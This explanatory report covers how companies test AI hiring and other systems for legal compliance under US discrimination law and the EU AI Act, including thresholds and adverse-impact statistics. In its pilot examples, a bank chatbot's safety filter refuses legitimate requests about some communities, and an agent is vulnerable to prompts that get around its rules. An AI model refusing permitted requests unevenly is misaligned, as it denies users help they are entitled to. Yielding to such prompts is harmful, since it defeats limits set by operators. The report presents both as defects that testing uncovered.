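# How companies test AI systems for legal compliance

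## What legal compliance testing is and which laws call for it

Legal compliance testing of AI means checking whether an AI system meets the laws that govern its use, and producing evidence that it does. It matters most where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an insurance policy. Legislators wrote many of the relevant laws before such software existed, with human managers and loan officers in mind, so a company that uses an AI system for part of such a decision must work out how each legal duty applies to the system and how to measure compliance.

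Suppose a retail chain buys a tool that scores job applicants' CVs from 0 to 100, and recruiters open only the files in the top quarter. The vendor quotes an accuracy figure, but the chain still has to decide what to test before using the tool. It could check whether high scorers become good shop workers, whether women and older applicants reach the top quarter less often than others, whether someone using a screen reader can finish the application, and whether the system keeps enough of a record to explain a rejection a year later. These checks relate to different legal rules, and the vendor's accuracy figure can't replace any of them.

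Employers and vendors already face lawsuits over such tools. *Navigating the AI Employment Landscape in 2026* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software disproportionately rejected older, Black and disabled people. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in 2024, reasoning that a vendor could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a nationwide class of applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Some plaintiffs say their rejections arrived within minutes and at odd hours, which they take as a sign that no person had reviewed their applications.

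### What counts as a compliance test

A compliance test is a repeatable procedure whose result a company offers as evidence that an AI system meets a stated legal requirement. Suppose the retail chain counts how many men and how many women reached its top quarter over the past year, using a written method that someone else could follow. This is a compliance test if the chain uses the count to show that it does not discriminate. A meeting at which managers look over the tool and find it fair is not a compliance test, because nobody could repeat it and it doesn't check the tool against a particular legal rule.

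Companies also use capability evaluations, ethics reviews and certificates, which are easy to confuse with compliance tests. A capability evaluation measures how well a system performs a task, such as extracting work history from a CV, but a system can perform well and still break the law. In an ethics review, a company assesses a system against values it has chosen, which may be stricter than the law on some points and leave out others. A certificate is a document attesting that a system or a company meets some standard. Its legal value depends on the tests behind it and on whether any statute gives it force. EU law gives that force to very few documents. Under the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. A harmonised standard is a technical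 standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A code of practice carries no such presumption, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

Two of the four parties that take part in the testing are the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. In the example, the vendor is the developer and the retail chain is the deployer. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, defines a provider in its table of definitions as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A retailer that commissions a scoring tool and runs it under its own brand can therefore be a provider even if it wrote none of the code. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts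 six categories of actor in the Act, including importers and distributors, but developers and deployers do most of the testing.

An auditor, either an outside firm or a team within the company, examines the system and reports on it. Some laws require an outside firm. A regulator enforces the law and can demand the results. The main federal regulator for American employers is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In the EU, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement for AI systems. In the United States, private plaintiffs, such as rejected job applicants, can also sue.

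### The legal terms behind discrimination testing

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. US law distinguishes two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, for example with a scoring rule that deducts points for being over 50. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks adequate justification. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the classic example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may shut out more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it. An example closer to software, from New Jersey's regulations, is a scheduling filter that screens out applicants who cannot work on certain days for religious reasons.

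The nearest EU concept is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. To justify the practice, an employer must show that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

Neither concept makes an unequal result unlawful in itself. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) writes that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires. On that reading, the retail chain needs evidence that its screening measures what shop work requires, as well as a comparison of groups. The federal government now takes a narrower view of disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel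 (2026) declared the EEOC's interpretation unconstitutional. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the statute.

### Duties of outcome, process and disclosure

A duty of outcome requires a company to achieve or avoid a particular result. The ban on discrimination is the main example. It usually doesn't specify a testing procedure, so the company has to choose the data, the measure and how much difference is too much, and a court may later disagree with all of these choices.

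A duty of process requires a company to take steps such as running a test, assessing risks or keeping records. The law sets out at least part of the procedure, and a regulator can check fairly easily whether the company followed it. A duty of disclosure requires a company to tell people something, for instance that software scored their application. It calls for a modest amount of testing, because a company cannot truthfully describe what a system does without checking.

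A company that meets one legal duty can still breach another. Since January 2026, one Illinois statute has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups and has required them to notify applicants and employees when they use AI in recruitment, promotion or dismissal. If the retail chain notifies every applicant in Chicago but its tool unlawfully screens out older people, it has met the notice requirement but violated the ban on discrimination. If the chain uses the tool in New York City without commissioning the independent audit that the city's Local Law 144 requires, it breaks that law even if the tool treats all groups alike and no applicant is harmed.

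Legislators can also change the kind of duty a law imposes. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Colorado replaced an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination with requirements for notice, record-keeping and human review.

### The main laws

The table lists what the main laws require of a company that uses or sells a hiring tool. The dates for California, New Jersey and Illinois come from K&L Gates.

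| Law | What the company must test or show | From when |
|---|---|---|
| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | No set test; the employer must be able to justify a practice with a disparate impact | In force; Congress wrote disparate impact into the text in 1991 |
| EU equality directives | No set test; the employer must be able to justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group | In force; adopted from 2000 |
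| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit in the year before use, with a public summary | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California employment regulations | No discriminatory effect; bias testing can support a defence; records for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | Evaluation of automated hiring tools for disparate impact | 15 December 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | No discriminatory effect; notice to applicants and employees | 1 January 2026 |
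| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, records and human review | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness, human oversight and documentation | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems built into products | The same, as part of the product's own safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Colorado's date may be delayed because the AI company x.AI has challenged the law in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Texas also has an AI statute, in force since January 2026, but it focuses on government agencies and imposes few requirements on private employers.

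A company that hires in several places faces all of these requirements at once. For most of the American laws in the table, it will need to compare outcomes across groups, even if the statute doesn't mention it, because that is how it would discover a disparate impact before a plaintiff did.

### The EU timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act gives developers the most direction on what to examine, but its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a stand-alone system in a sensitive area listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education or credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Or it may be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, where the AI has a safety function and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

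Developers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment to show that their systems meet the Act's requirements. The developer of a hiring tool does this assessment itself. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessment body. Developers must also write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, so the test results must be in a form that an authority can check.

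These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council of member-state governments approved it on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new timetable is as follows.

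| Date | What begins to apply under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans on harmful practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, without the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
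| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

According to the regulation's preamble, the reason for the delay was that standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping to August 2026 would have raised costs without good cause. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By late October 2026 one standard had come out, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the European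 Parliament briefing lists the rest as still in development. A developer who wanted to test a hiring tool against the Act in 2026 would therefore have had almost no agreed method for meeting its requirements.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. The exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. It depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a scoring tool in November 2027 may go on selling the same tool for years without a conformity assessment. The scope of the exemption will therefore depend largely on what authorities treat as a significant change, particularly for software that its developer retrains every few months.

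The law firm Loyens & Loeff stresses that the postponement leaves the substance of the Act's risk-based framework unchanged and gives companies, especially smaller ones, time to prepare. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to that lack of change. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU merely bought itself time. Whether the time proves useful depends largely on the missing standards. The retail chain's European shops gain less than the new dates suggest, because the ban on indirect discrimination already covers their hiring, regardless of the AI Act.

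### Other sources of tests, and why discrimination leads

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The AI Act also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Its amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them reuse the relevant parts of the privacy assessment. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a vendor that advertises a tool as free of bias needs test results to support the claim. Product safety law requires manufacturers of machines and medical devices to show that a failure will not injure anyone. Accessibility law leads companies to check whether disabled people can use a system. For a hiring tool, this may mean trying the application form with a screen reader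 or giving candidates more time in a recorded interview.

Testing for discrimination in hiring is more developed than any of these other ways of judging automated decisions about people, mainly because employers were doing it long before they bought AI. Since 1978, the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have told American employers how to examine a selection method, such as a written exam or an interview. The law firm Reed Smith lists the routines that developed around the guidelines: four-fifths rule calculations, a rule of thumb for comparing groups' selection rates; validation studies, which gather evidence that a method measures or predicts what the job requires; and reviews of alternative practices. It also helps that employers know who applied and who advanced, so they can easily count outcomes, whereas harm to privacy or dignity can rarely be counted.

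The EEOC may rescind the Guidelines themselves. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, that would rescind their interpretive parts, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission was under White House review in October. Reed Smith expects some employers to scale back their testing in response and warns them that legal risk remains even with less federal scrutiny. State laws still apply, and so does Title VII, under which a rejected applicant can sue without the EEOC's support.

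## Turning a legal requirement into a test

The Uniform Guidelines gave American employers a ready-made test for selection methods. Few other legal duties come with one, so a company usually has to design its own. The design takes six steps, and at each step the test can depart from what the law requires.

### From a duty to a test result

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" (European Commission, *Article 15*). From December 2027, the vendor of the retail chain's CV-scoring tool will need evidence that the tool meets this requirement.

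A lawyer first identifies the legal duty and who bears it. Here the vendor bears it, because Articles 9 to 15 bind developers. The lawyer must also define "the system", because hiring tools often combine parts from several suppliers. A CV parser that shows no bias on its own may contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off, as Sharma and Molamohammadi argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). If the lawyer's definition includes only the ranking model, the test won't cover the parser or the cut-off, and every supplier can honestly report a pass even if the combined tool discriminates.

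Next, the lawyer and someone who knows the work state a factual claim that must be true for the company to meet the duty. Evidence could contradict the claim that "applicants with higher scores turn out to be better shop workers," whereas "the tool is accurate" is too vague to check. The risk at this step is that the claim is narrower than the duty. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, so a claim about only the month of launch would miss part of the duty.

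The third step is to choose a measurable property. Nobody can measure "a good shop worker" directly, but the vendor could use managers' ratings after six months, or whether the person is still employed after a year. Engineers tend to choose whatever the database already holds, so someone who runs shops should make the final decision. A poor choice can invalidate all the later steps. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes software in American hospitals that used past health-care costs as a measure of medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. The software could still have passed a test of how well it predicted costs.

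An engineer or statistician then picks the population, the data and the metric. The vendor knows how hired applicants performed but not how rejected ones would have, so its data cover only part of the population the tool assesses. Accuracy can also be a misleading metric. If 5 applicants in 100 are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is right 95% of the time. The share of suitable applicants that the tool finds would be more informative.

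The fifth step, setting a threshold, requires more than one profession. An engineer can show how many good applicants the chain would lose at each possible threshold, and a lawyer can estimate what a court would accept, but a manager has to take responsibility for the choice. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) note that for bias, robustness, accuracy and explainability there is no consensus on what threshold counts as compliance in a given context. They expect much of the assessment to rest on expert judgement and want assessors to document how they handled the question. The vendor should set the threshold before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always find one that the tool passes.

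Finally, the company decides who can stop the launch if the tool fails, whether the vendor then retrains the model or restricts its use, and who tells the customers. Managers make these decisions, and a lawyer advises on any duty to report. A vendor that retrains and retests on the same data until the tool passes will learn little about how it performs on new applicants. If the vendor has no plan for a failed test, the result mainly serves as proof that it knew about the problem.

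Very few people can check all six steps. An engineer asked to assess robustness will look for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer reading Article 15 will think about obligations and the state of the art. Buscemi and colleagues observe that neither can easily judge whether the other's work is adequate.

### Precise rules and open standards

A legal rule that is already precise loses little when it is turned into a test. Colorado's original AI Act, since replaced, would have required companies to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated. A script can count the days between discovery and notice for any number of cases, and everyone who runs it will get the same answer. A lawyer needs to review the rule once, to settle questions such as which event counts as notice.

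Even this rule was only partly precise, because the 90 days began when the company discovered discrimination. The script could show that a notice was on time, but not that the company should have noticed the problem a year earlier.

An open standard uses words such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", whose application depends on the case. Legislators have good reason to write this way, because a single accuracy figure for a CV screener, a credit model and a medical device would suit none of them and would soon be out of date. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as "appropriate" or "sufficient" for its own system.

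### Representative data: a worked example

A legal requirement can leave out much of the detail a test needs. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. It gives no percentage for judging whether data meets this standard. For a system without a trained model, such as a set of hand-written filtering rules, the requirement covers only the testing data.

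Suppose a minority group makes up 13% of the country's population, 8% of the people who work in an occupation and 20% of those who apply for jobs in it. A vendor trains its hiring tool on data in which 10% of the records come from this group. If "sufficiently representative" means that the group's share of the data must at least equal its share of a reference population, the data passes when the vendor compares it with the occupation's workers but fails when the vendor compares it with the country's population or the applicants.

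| Reference population | Group's share | Share in the data (10%) divided by group's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the occupation | 8% | 1.25 | Pass |
| National population | 13% | 0.77 | Fail |
| Applicants | 20% | 0.50 | Fail |

The result also depends on the threshold. A vendor that tolerates a shortfall of a quarter would also pass on the national population, since 0.77 is above 0.75, but would fail with a tolerance of a fifth, which requires at least 0.80.

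The wording of Article 10 supports comparing the data with applicants. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the developer intends the system to be used on, and a hiring tool is used on applicants. The data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting. But a vendor with 300 customers has 300 pools of applicants, and it may not know the make-up of any of them when it trains the model. It could reasonably use the make-up of the occupation instead, and its data would then pass.

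A group's share of the data may also be the wrong thing to measure. If a group makes up 10% of a test set of 600 people, the set includes only 60 of its members. If the tool misjudges a fifth of them, the vendor's estimate of that error rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. With 5,000 people from the group, the uncertainty falls to about 1 point, whatever share of the data they make up. A vendor that wants to know how its tool treats a small group may therefore need to include more of the group's members than a sample matching any of the three populations would contain. Even the right number of records does not help if they are misleading, for instance because past managers rated the group's members unfairly. Article 10 deals with this separately by requiring developers to examine the data for possible bias and to state what they assume the data measure.

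### What Articles 9 to 15 ask developers to show

Developers of high-risk systems can derive tests from seven articles of the AI Act, including Article 10. Each article leaves something for the developer to decide. The test results go into the technical documentation that supports the conformity assessment.

| Article | Subject | What a test could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Whether each listed risk has a countermeasure that works | Whether the list is complete, and how much risk may remain |
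| 10 | Data | Groups' shares, errors and gaps | Which population to compare with, and how much is sufficient |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Whether every required item is present | Whether the content is good enough |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Whether staff can reconstruct a past decision from the logs | Which events deserve a log entry |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Whether recruiters understand the instructions after reading them | How well they need to understand |
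| 14 | Human oversight | Whether people notice and correct the system's errors | How many errors they must catch |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Error rates, including with damaged inputs or under attack | Which level is appropriate |

Article 14 requires a different kind of test, because the developer has to observe people as well as software. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The Act is unusual in mentioning this bias explicitly, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications.

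A developer could test oversight by planting errors. Suppose ten recruiters each review 100 scored CVs, 10 of which the tester has given the wrong score. If the recruiters correct 70 of the 100 planted errors and leave most of the correct scores alone, their oversight has some value, but if they correct only 15, it has little. A second group could review the same CVs without scores, to show whether seeing the scores causes the missed errors. If that group judges 80 of the 100 wrongly scored CVs correctly and the first group corrected only 15, the scores are probably misleading the recruiters. The test has to reproduce normal working conditions, including the workload, because people catch more errors when they have plenty of time and know they are being watched.

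Observation after launch is cheaper but harder to interpret. DLA Piper recommends that companies record and analyse the cases in which people override the system. But if recruiters override only 2% of scores, the tool may be nearly always right, or the recruiters may not be paying attention. Tests with planted errors give more convincing evidence, but they don't settle whether the developer has met its legal duty to enable oversight, because a recruiter may miss an error despite having every means of spotting it.

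Accuracy and robustness are hard to test for because the Act sets no minimum level for either. It only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms either, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

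Article 15 does, however, require developers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and a deployer can test the system against these. If the vendor declares that its tool finds 85% of suitable applicants and the retail chain measures 60% among its own applicants, the chain has evidence of a problem even without an agreed benchmark. A tester can also check robustness by submitting the same CV as a PDF and as a Word file, or with two sections swapped, and comparing the scores. A change of 30 points out of 100 would be hard to defend on any reading of "appropriate", but whether a change of 3 points is acceptable is a matter of judgement.

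### Harmonised standards

The EU relies on technical experts to fill these gaps in advance by writing harmonised standards. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, listed in its *General FAQ*, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Commission reviews each finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal if it finds that the standard accurately reflects the law. An annex shows which clause of the standard corresponds to which legal requirement.

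Publication in the Official Journal creates the presumption of conformity, which in practice shifts the burden of proof. Without a standard, the vendor would have to persuade an authority that its data were sufficiently representative. If the vendor had followed a standard on that point, the authority would have to prove that the system breaks the law anyway. Under the European Commission's standardisation request, the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A standard that covered cybersecurity but not accuracy would create no presumption about accuracy.

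So far only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has this status. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard supports compliance with Article 17, which concerns how a developer organises its work. A developer can therefore now obtain a presumption that its internal procedures comply with the Act, but not that its data, accuracy or human oversight do. The older international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, is no substitute because the Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the Act.

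The next table shows the status of the main drafts in July 2026. It draws on Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), except for the entry on transparency and human oversight, which comes from Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Draft | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
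| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Transparency; human oversight | prEN 18229-2; prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over; a new vote to follow |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

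The two drafts that matter most for discrimination were thus among the furthest behind. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a set of slides by the head of the drafting group (Davenport, 2025), suggests why. Davenport marked the draft's section on measures of bias "help welcomed". He also explained that the group had left out the conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, partly because its members did not know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". The outline of the data standard deals mostly with procedure, such as planning, annotation and keeping test data independent. The finished standard may therefore specify how the vendor should choose and justify a reference population without naming a percentage.

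In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to speed up the work by asking for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). There are also doubts about how openly the bodies work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

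Companies will need time to apply whatever standards are published. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about a study that interviewed 23 European AI providers, estimates that applying a single standard takes 6 to 12 months. A vendor that needs 12 months would have to start by early December 2026 to meet the 2 December 2027 deadline.

### Research on better specifications

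Researchers have looked for more systematic ways to turn legal requirements into tests. Ramadan and colleagues start with a requirement that a bank might write, that its loan approval system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". This is too vague to test. "Fairly" might refer to approval rates or to errors, and "financial background" might include income, employment history or place of residence, some of which can stand in for protected characteristics.

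They propose that a fairness requirement should specify at least whom it protects, which protected characteristics should not affect the decision, which other attributes the system may justifiably use even if groups differ on them, and which notion of fairness applies. A better version of the bank's requirement might read, "Among applicants for personal loans, sex and ethnicity must not influence approval, income and existing debt may, and people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group." An engineer can build a test from that, and a lawyer can see what to object to, such as a notion of fairness that differs from the one the law uses.

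A precise requirement can still miss a problem if it covers only one component of a system. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank whose identity check lawfully uses nationality and place of birth to produce a money-laundering risk score. If the bank feeds that score into its credit model, nationality may influence the loan decision even though it is not one of the model's inputs. The team plans two tools, FairReq to help engineers write requirements and FairCheck to verify them during design, both built on a structured map of fairness concepts and laws. Their position paper reports no results from either tool.

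Companies can also share a mapping from law to test instead of each inventing their own. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page turns that article into yes/no questions, such as whether the developer has documented error rates and completed robustness test reports. The appliedAI Institute links engineering practices to individual paragraphs of the law. For instance, it links software containers to Article 15 because they give a system a consistent environment to run in. These lists help developers find omissions, but a developer can answer yes to every question about whether a report exists even when the report describes a system that performs badly.

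Buscemi and colleagues propose a broader framework, MARLA (map, assess, report, learn, adapt). Developers map a legal requirement to a test, run it and report the results in a comparable form. Regulators and standards bodies then learn from many such reports and adapt their guidance, and the cycle starts again. The purpose is consistency, because if every company translates Article 10 in its own way, the same rule will mean different things in Luxembourg and Italy. MARLA deliberately doesn't prescribe how to translate any particular requirement into a test, and Buscemi and colleagues concede that this translation is the real difficulty.

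In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) want to automate the whole process. They argue that manual compliance will become unworkable because AI systems contain dozens of models, often from outside suppliers, and change so frequently that an assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. They also cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act costs up to 17% of the total cost of a system.

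In their design, an "Inspector" receives information about an AI system and diagnoses whether it complies. If it doesn't, a "Mechanic" tries to repair it, for example by cleaning a dataset or retraining a model, and the Inspector checks again. They repeat this until the Inspector finds no breach, and start again when something changes. The Inspector needs complete, current and verifiable information. Its diagnosis has to identify the faulty dataset and the provision it violates, because the Mechanic couldn't work out what to fix from a single compliance score.

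Marino and Lane consider a wrong finding of compliance the worst error, because nobody then fixes the system. They therefore ask for high precision, meaning that most of the systems the Inspector clears should actually comply. That requirement may not be strict enough. Suppose 80 of 100 systems comply, and the Inspector clears 75 of them along with 10 of the 20 that don't. Its precision is 75 out of 85, or 88%, even though it cleared half of the noncompliant systems.

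A more basic difficulty is that calculating such figures requires knowing which systems really comply. That is easy to establish for a 90-day deadline, but for "sufficiently representative" data it takes the same expert judgement that the Inspector is supposed to replace. Automation therefore looks most promising for precise rules and for repeating a test that people have already agreed on.

### Whether compliance is measurable at all

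The lack of agreed thresholds supports a more radical objection, that nobody can measure compliance with the AI Act. Measuring compliance requires a defined quantity and a threshold for it, and the terms "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data provide neither. Two competent assessors could agree on every fact about the hiring tool, including that 10% of its data comes from the minority group, and still reach opposite conclusions because one compared that figure with the group's share of the occupation and the other with its share of applicants. On this view, a certificate of compliance mainly reflects the assessor's assumptions.

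The objection is convincing against any single score or verdict that a company presents as a measurement of compliance, but weaker against individual tests, which can produce evidence about a legal question without settling it. For example, Buscemi and colleagues tested a customer chatbot for bias at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg. Customer-facing staff helped expand the list of sensitive categories from seven to eleven and wrote more than a hundred test questions in English, French and German. Thousands of test runs revealed no overt discrimination, but they showed that the safety filter rejected some legitimate requests about certain communities as inappropriate, while the chatbot answered equivalent requests about others. This was clearly a problem even without a legal threshold, and the bank decided to correct it.

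In a second pilot, the team tested an Italian start-up's AI agent, which helps companies write data protection impact assessments. The system was not high-risk, but the start-up asked for tests of accuracy and robustness. Performance differed so much between English, Italian and French that a test in one language would have been misleading. The agent was also vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its rules, and the start-up added safeguards. No data protection expert took part, so the testers had to assume what the right answers were. The start-up paid the computing costs, which limited the number of tests. Buscemi and colleagues present both cases as illustrations and do not claim that their framework improved the outcome.

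Both pilots produced stronger evidence of defects than of compliance. A refused request or a successful attack shows that something is wrong, whereas a clean result covers only the languages, groups and inputs that the testers tried. A developer can use a clean result to support a claim of compliance, but must still explain why those were the right things to test.

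## Measuring adverse impact

A company testing an AI hiring system for discrimination can start from a threshold that regulators have set. The Uniform Guidelines treat a selection method as suspect when one group passes it at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. Employers, vendors and auditors now apply this calculation, which needs only a spreadsheet, to AI tools. The result depends heavily on which applicants, jobs and cutoff scores the tester uses, so two honest testers can reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

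### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome. For the retail chain's CV-scoring tool, that outcome is a place in the top quarter. The impact ratio compares each group with the one that does best:

Selection rate = applicants selected from the group ÷ all applicants from the group

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

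If 30% of men and 21% of women reach the top quarter, the impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70. This is below 0.8, so under the four-fifths rule it is a sign of adverse impact.

Under the Guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and chance could explain it, or if a special recruitment drive brought in unusual applicants from one group. If an employer keeps no records, agencies may infer adverse impact when a group is under-represented in the job.

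The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they set no threshold for the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*. They also apply first to the whole selection process for a job. If the retail chain ends up hiring women and men at similar rates, federal agencies will not usually expect it to examine the CV tool separately. This policy covers only agency enforcement, so a rejected applicant can still sue over the tool. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, but the impact ratio will probably remain in use because New York City's audit rules use it too.

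### Statistical significance

The impact ratio measures the size of a difference but not how easily chance could have produced it. Testers commonly check this with a two-sample z-test. The test assumes that both groups have the same underlying chance of selection and compares the observed gap with the variation that chance alone would typically cause:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If both groups have the same underlying chance of being selected, z will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. By convention, a result outside that range is statistically significant.

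Suppose one of the chain's shops selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the combined rate is 17 of 40, or 42.5%. The formula's denominator is √(0.425 × 0.575 × 0.1), or 0.156, so z is 0.15 ÷ 0.156, or 0.96. The next table compares this shop with a national employer that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 47% of 10,000 women.

| Employer | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significance test |
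|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shop, 20 men and 20 women | 0.70 | Adverse impact | 0.96 | Not significant |
| National employer, 10,000 men and 10,000 women | 0.94 | No adverse impact | 4.2 | Significant |

The two standards disagree in both cases. In the shop, two more successful women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Even if 20 men and 20 women each had a 50% chance of selection, the ratio would fall below 0.8 for women about 23% of the time, and for men just as often. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ.

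Chance is not a plausible explanation for the national employer's gap of three percentage points, but it is harder to decide whether the gap matters in practice. The gap may look small, but it means 300 fewer successful women. At a large enough employer, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the z-test can't replace a judgement about whether the difference is large enough to matter.

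A tester who requires both a low ratio and a significant difference will therefore clear both employers, while one who treats either as sufficient will flag both. The standards agree more often when the sample is moderately large. At selection rates of 50% and 40%, for instance, the ratio is 0.8, and the difference becomes statistically significant at about 190 applicants per group.

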